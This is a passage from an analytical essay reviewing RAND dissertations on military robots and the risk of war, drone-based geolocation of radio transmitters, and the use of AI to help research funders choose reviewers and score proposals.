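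Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, write that we still know little about how people think about military AI. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets.

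That experiment measured support for a weapon, while Marcinek measured support for an intervention. Someone might oppose a war and still prefer that robots fight it instead of soldiers. High support for autonomous weapons in China is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese public would welcome a conflict.

### Accidents, restraint and human control

All three of Marcinek's routes to war involve a deliberate decision to fight. Wong and colleagues were also concerned about accidental escalation. In their wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame can show how this might happen, but not how often it would. Their report recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians. The Patriot shootings of 2003 would be a good first case to study.

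Unmanned weapons can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead. Unmanned weapons may therefore make small clashes more frequent but less likely to grow into wars. The toy calculation can't show this because it covers only the decision to attack.

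The political scientist Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether war will become "costless" in human terms as machines replace people at the front, or whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice. A state that has lost only machines can build more, so an enemy that wants it to give in may decide to attack its people. If so, robots would move some of the suffering from soldiers to civilians, and leaders who expected few human losses would be wrong.

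Governments have so far focused on keeping humans involved. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover conventional weapons, the subject of Marcinek's advice.

A broader agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would have to define "involved". It could require a person to approve every target, or only to switch on a system like the Patriot and watch it. A strict rule might reduce the risk of accidental escalation by giving people time to notice mistakes. It would do much less about the incentives Marcinek describes, since a human leader can still order an invasion because robots make the likely losses look small. Strict rules would also be hard to agree on. *New Determinants of the Balance of Power* (Abrihan, 2025) describes a technological arms race that is gradually becoming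 a determining factor in the world order, and countries in a race have little reason to accept limits that a rival might secretly ignore.

### Later use at RAND and Livermore

There is little sign so far that other researchers have used *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, which RAND published only in July 2026. One of RAND's research centers lists the dissertation on its website, which makes it easier to find but isn't evidence of its influence.

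Marcinek was a research associate at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research while she was still working on the model for her dissertation, so the center supported the research. That gave her access to deterrence specialists outside RAND, but it isn't evidence that Livermore later adopted her findings.

Her report with Han also doesn't count as later use of the dissertation, because RAND published it in March 2023, five months before she submitted the dissertation. The two are better understood as parallel projects. The report covers what Russia wanted from military robots, and the dissertation considers what such robots might lead a country to do. RAND's peer review of the report gives some support to her account of Russian aims, but none to the game-theoretic model.

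Marcinek has also written about Poland, which could find itself in the position of the third country in her model. *Polish Armed Forces Modernization*, which she wrote with Boston, outlines Poland's plans to expand its forces and assesses where American support would do most for deterrence and defense. The subject is close to her advice about making commitments credible, but that alone doesn't show that the report uses her earlier work.

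*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to look for ways AI can support mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Marcinek also recommends mass, meaning large numbers of forces or weapons, which could improve American prospects of success. But the report appeared in January 2026, six months before RAND published her dissertation, and many analysts have reached the same view about mass from watching the war in Ukraine.

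## Assessing single technologies: drones and AI in research funding

Kimberly Hale's 2012 dissertation examines whether the US military should use drones it already owned to locate radio transmitters. This is easier to test than Marcinek's subject, wars that haven't happened. American forces had 163 drones in February 2003 and more than 6,000 by the time Hale wrote. She argues that the military rushed them to war without studying how their sensors could complement each other. She concludes that large drones could usefully locate transmitters with only small changes. Her model gives good reason to think the technique would help drones find people using radios, but much less evidence on whether it is worth the money, because she estimates the cost of the staff but not of the equipment.

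### Two curves that cross

The military usually located transmitters by direction finding. An aircraft measures the angle at which a signal arrives, flies on and measures it again. The transmitter lies where lines drawn along the two angles cross. A single aircraft needs two or three minutes for this, so a short transmission may end before the second measurement. The aircraft also needs a directional antenna at least as wide as the signal's wavelength. At 35 megahertz, a frequency that some military radios use, the antenna would be about 8.6 meters across, which is longer than a Predator drone.

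Hale's alternative uses two aircraft with small, ordinary antennas. If d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the transmitter, s₁ and s₂ are the speeds at which they are approaching it, f is the signal's frequency and c is the speed of light, then:

- time difference = (d₁ − d₂) / c
- frequency difference = f (s₁ − s₂) / c

Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometers per second. If the signal reaches one aircraft 10 microseconds before the other, the transmitter must be about 3 kilometers closer to that aircraft. On a map, the places that fit this description form a curve called a hyperbola.

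The frequencies give another curve. An aircraft flying toward a transmitter receives a slightly higher frequency than one flying away, just as a siren sounds higher while it approaches. At 164 megahertz, an aircraft flying straight at the transmitter at 100 meters per second receives a signal about 55 hertz too high. The difference between the frequencies the two aircraft receive depends on where the transmitter is, so only locations along a curve fit the measured difference. The transmitter should be where this curve crosses the hyperbola.

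### How accurate the location would be

Small errors in the measurements shift both curves. Hale built a model that adds random errors of about 10 meters to each aircraft's true position, 5 centimeters per second to its velocity and 100 nanoseconds to the clocks. The clock error alone changes the path difference by 30 meters. The model then estimates the location that best fits the faulty measurements. Over 500 trials, the spread of these estimates forms an ellipse on the map.

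In Hale's example, two well-placed aircraft produce an ellipse of 2,210 square meters, about a third the size of a soccer field. She then changes one factor at a time.

| Change to the example | Area of the ellipse (square meters) |
|---|---|
| No change | 2,210 |
| The two aircraft are much closer together | 65,000 |
| A third aircraft joins | 392 |
| Half the error in position | 2,070 |
| Half the error in velocity | 1,230 |
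| One-tenth of the error in the clocks | 615 |

The positions of the aircraft matter most, and better clocks would help far more than better position data.

These areas make the technique look more precise than it is. Hale's example uses a one-standard-deviation ellipse, which in two dimensions contains only about 39 percent of the estimates. An ellipse containing 95 percent would be six times as large, or about 13,000 square meters in the basic example, which is still small enough to aim a camera.

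The model also starts each search at the transmitter's true location, which a real operator wouldn't know. The two curves can cross in more than one place, and starting there makes it easy to pick the right crossing. A third aircraft would usually show which crossing is right, but with only two, an operator could pick the wrong one, and the model leaves out such mistakes.

A reviewer raised the related problem that the model discards trials in which the search fails, and these might be the worst cases. Hale replied that typically fewer than 5 percent of trials failed, and that failures were common only where the result was already too poor to use. She thanks an outside reader, Sarah Robinson, as well as her committee, so this dissertation was checked more than RAND promises.

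### Would the drones be in the right places?

Hale assumed that drone crews would keep choosing flight paths to suit their cameras or radar and would locate transmitters only as a secondary task. She simulated five combinations of common flight patterns, running the model 200,000 times for each. About 90 percent of the results had an ellipse smaller than one square kilometer, which she calls medium accuracy. About 6 percent of attempts failed because the aircraft were badly placed.

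Hale's standard for a direct attack is 100 square meters, and the simulated pairs rarely met it. Her results better support using the technique to guide another sensor, although her introduction suggests it could be accurate enough for targeting.

Hale also checked whether enough drones would be near each other. The Air Force planned to have 65 drone patrols available by 2013. She placed different numbers of patrols at random over an area the size of Afghanistan, along with 20 imaginary transmitters. With ten patrols at 15,000 feet, the drones could locate about a quarter of the transmitters with medium or high accuracy. With 20 patrols at 30,000 feet, they could locate almost 95 percent that accurately.

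The simulation ignores mountains, which is a serious omission for Afghanistan. Seen from a transmitter 200 kilometers away, a drone at 30,000 feet is less than two degrees above the horizon, so a ridge 200 meters high and 5 kilometers from the transmitter could block the signal. On the other hand, real patrols gather where the fighting is, so they may overlap more there than random ones would. The 95 percent figure is best read as an estimate for flat country.

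### The price of the extra capability

Many of the parts already existed. The Predator had a radio antenna that covered the right frequencies, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a system for fighter aircraft that used the same technique. A targeting pod based on that system cost about $750,000. Hale treats that price as an upper limit, because drones could use something simpler.

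An operator has to choose which frequencies to monitor, check the results and pass them on. She estimates that the Air Force would need 291 more people if each of 65 patrols needed its own operator around the clock, or 40 more if one operator could handle four drones and there were only 35 patrols. Each patrol already required about 63 people to process its video, so even 291 would be a modest addition.

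Hale estimates the staff cost at $3 million to $20.6 million a year. The top figure seems to be a mistake. At her rate of $76,680 per person, 291 people would cost $22.3 million, while $20.6 million would pay for 269, roughly the number needed for 60 patrols. The difference is too small to affect her conclusion.

The missing equipment costs matter more. The Air Force had about 180 large drones. Equipping all of them at the upper limit of $750,000 each would cost $135 million, about six times the highest annual staff cost, before installation and maintenance. Hale acknowledges the gap, calls her research a "proof of concept" and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and a demonstration before the military goes further.

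### Pointing a camera at a signal

A drone's video camera shows a small area in detail, so its operator needs to know where to point it. A radio receiver covers a much wider area but can't show who is holding the radio. Hale's argument for combining the two sensors depends on speed, because a target can move while the camera is searching for it.

In one of Hale's examples, the first ellipse covers half a square kilometer and the target travels at 50 kilometers per hour. After a minute's delay, the target could be anywhere in an area of almost 5 square kilometers. Each camera takes about seven seconds to check a spot and move to the next. Two cameras could search the original area in a little over a minute, but they would need almost 11 minutes to search the larger one, and the target would keep moving during that time.

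Hale found that her technique led to a faster search than direction finding by a single aircraft, even when the signal lasted three minutes. But in her summary of the methods, she rates direction finding by several aircraft as "nearly instantaneous" too, so much of the gain in speed comes from using two aircraft rather than one. The stronger argument for her technique is that it doesn't need a large antenna, which makes it practical on a drone.

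Fast equipment helps little if the operator has to wait for permission to move the camera. Hale recommends orders that state the purpose of a mission and let drone crews talk directly to the troops they support. These changes could improve cooperation between sensors even if the military never bought the new equipment.

### Hale's dissertation and later RAND work

Hale took typical data rates for drone cameras from the 2010 Navy study led by Brien Alkire, her committee chair. She used them for a technical comparison, which doesn't establish that the study gave her the research question.

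Of the later publications RAND lists for Alkire, *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2016) is the closest to her staffing analysis. It covers the kind of work for which Hale estimated staffing. A 2025 report that Alkire co-wrote on a model of missile jamming is closer to her work on radio signals. Both are worth checking for reuse of her model.

### AI and the choice of research to fund

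In *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research*, Al-Ibrahim (2024) asks how AI could help funding agencies choose which research to support. Hale could measure success in square meters, but the quality of funding choices is much harder to judge because results can take years and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have achieved. Al-Ibrahim examined more than 400 funding agencies, drew up a shortlist of 30, and interviewed agency staff, AI experts and people who had received funding.

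Al-Ibrahim concludes that AI can make funding decisions more effective and fairer if agencies combine it with human expertise. He finds it especially promising for assigning reviewers and managing proposals. The case for using AI to help assign reviewers is fairly strong, but it is much harder to show that AI makes funding decisions fairer.

He starts from the view that peer review is slow, expensive and sometimes biased. He cites an estimate that peer review for scientific journals takes 15 million hours and costs £1.9 billion a year worldwide, which gives only a rough idea of what funders could save. He also discusses breaches of confidentiality at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. AI can make that problem worse if reviewers paste proposals into a chatbot. In June 2023, nine months before he submitted the dissertation, the NIH barred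 its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze proposals or write critiques.

### From choosing reviewers to allocating money

Al-Ibrahim's framework covers the process from collecting reviews to allocating funds. To match proposals with reviewers, he compared three ways of measuring how similar two texts are. The simplest counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It could miss a match between a proposal on "myocardial infarction" and an expert on "heart attacks". The second turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that related texts have similar numbers. The third uses a large language model to score the similarity.

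Matching grant applications to reviewers is a good use of AI because a person can correct a bad match before it affects a decision. Computer science conferences have used text to match papers to reviewers since about 2010. The closest match isn't always the best reviewer, because a scientist working on almost the same problem may be a direct competitor of the applicant.

For scoring, Al-Ibrahim used fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp categories with degrees. A proposal might count as 60 percent "highly innovative" and 40 percent "moderately innovative". Rules then combine these ratings into a recommendation. This avoids treating a score of 69 as completely different from 70. But someone still has to decide where each category begins and ends, and that choice can determine which proposals are funded.

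He also compared a machine-learning model's predictions with the decisions of peer reviewers. Agreement would show that the model can reproduce reviewers' decisions, but not that it identifies better research. A model trained on biased decisions could also reproduce the bias. The alternative is to compare the predictions with each project's later results, but rejected projects often have none.

Al-Ibrahim recommends transparent algorithms and tools that explain their output. One of these tools, SHAP, divides a prediction among the facts used to make it. Suppose a model gives an average proposal a 30 percent chance of funding. Knowing only that a proposal is innovative raises this to 50 percent, knowing only that it is cheap raises it to 40 percent, and knowing both raises it to 70 percent. Innovation adds 20 points if it is counted before the low cost and 30 if it is counted after, so SHAP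 assigns it the average, 25. The low cost gets the remaining 15 points of the 40-point increase.

An applicant could use SHAP to see why the model gave a low score, but the explanation can still hide unfairness. If a model favors famous universities because their applicants cite more previous grants, SHAP may attribute the high scores to the grants without listing the university as a factor.

### Applicants use AI too

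Since Al-Ibrahim submitted his dissertation, researchers have learned more about how applicants use AI. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, a team at Northwestern University studied all proposals for federal funding from two large universities between 2021 and 2025, including those that failed. It scored each one for signs of AI assistance.

AI use in grant proposals rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and proposals soon fell into two groups, one with little sign of AI and one with much more. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more AI involvement had less distinctive content. This doesn't prove that AI made them less distinctive, because researchers with conventional ideas may use it more.

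The study concerns writing rather than reviewing, but it matters for Al-Ibrahim's proposal because applications will be harder for text-based tools to sort if AI makes them more alike. A funder using a model trained on past winning applications could also favor the same conventional ideas that applicants' chatbots suggest. Agencies that want unusual research would then have to check whether their tools were filtering it out.

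Funders are already trying AI at several stages. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on responsible use by research funders, has case studies on using AI to score proposals before peer review at Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation and to assess the effects of research on society at the Research Council of Norway. The Research on Research Institute's *GRAIL* project is developing practical guidance for funders. The Global Research Council's *Research Management in the Era of AI* (2025) is a discussion paper for the annual meeting of the heads of national agencies. This activity supports Al-Ibrahim's view that the question is timely, but it doesn't show that AI improves funders' decisions.

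Using AI to score proposals before review is riskier than using it to suggest reviewers. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 proposals, of which 100 deserve funding, and each needs three reviews. A tool that rejects 300 proposals saves 900 reviews. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones, the agency loses five worthwhile projects, or one for every 180 reviews saved. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how many good proposals the agency could have funded and how many mistakes its human reviewers make. An agency could find out by sending a random sample of the rejected proposals to reviewers.

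Later use of the dissertation, which RAND published in June 2024, might appear in these newer projects or in the later work of its external reader, Jonathan Grant, a former president of RAND Europe who has long studied research funding. Similar recommendations would be weak evidence of use, since funders and computer scientists were already interested in matching and screening. Stronger evidence would be a funder that adopted the dissertation's framework or a RAND report that reused its comparison of matching methods.

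### Planning for technology that keeps changing

Al-Ibrahim's committee chair, Steven Popper, helped develop Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that suits this kind of problem. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, instead of choosing the best plan for the future they think most likely. RAND says many of the school's dissertations use or develop such methods. The tradition goes back to RAND's work in the 1950s and 1960s on Delphi, in which experts make forecasts separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

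Hale did something similar on a small scale when she varied the number of drones and their altitude. A fuller test would also have varied the terrain, the price of the equipment and the kinds of radio the enemy used. For research funding, the important uncertainties include how many applicants write with AI and whether a tool's mistakes fall mostly on unusual proposals. An agency that lets AI suggest reviewers could cope if either proved to be a problem, because its staff can override the suggestions. If it let AI reject proposals that no person had read, it might never discover the tool's mistakes.
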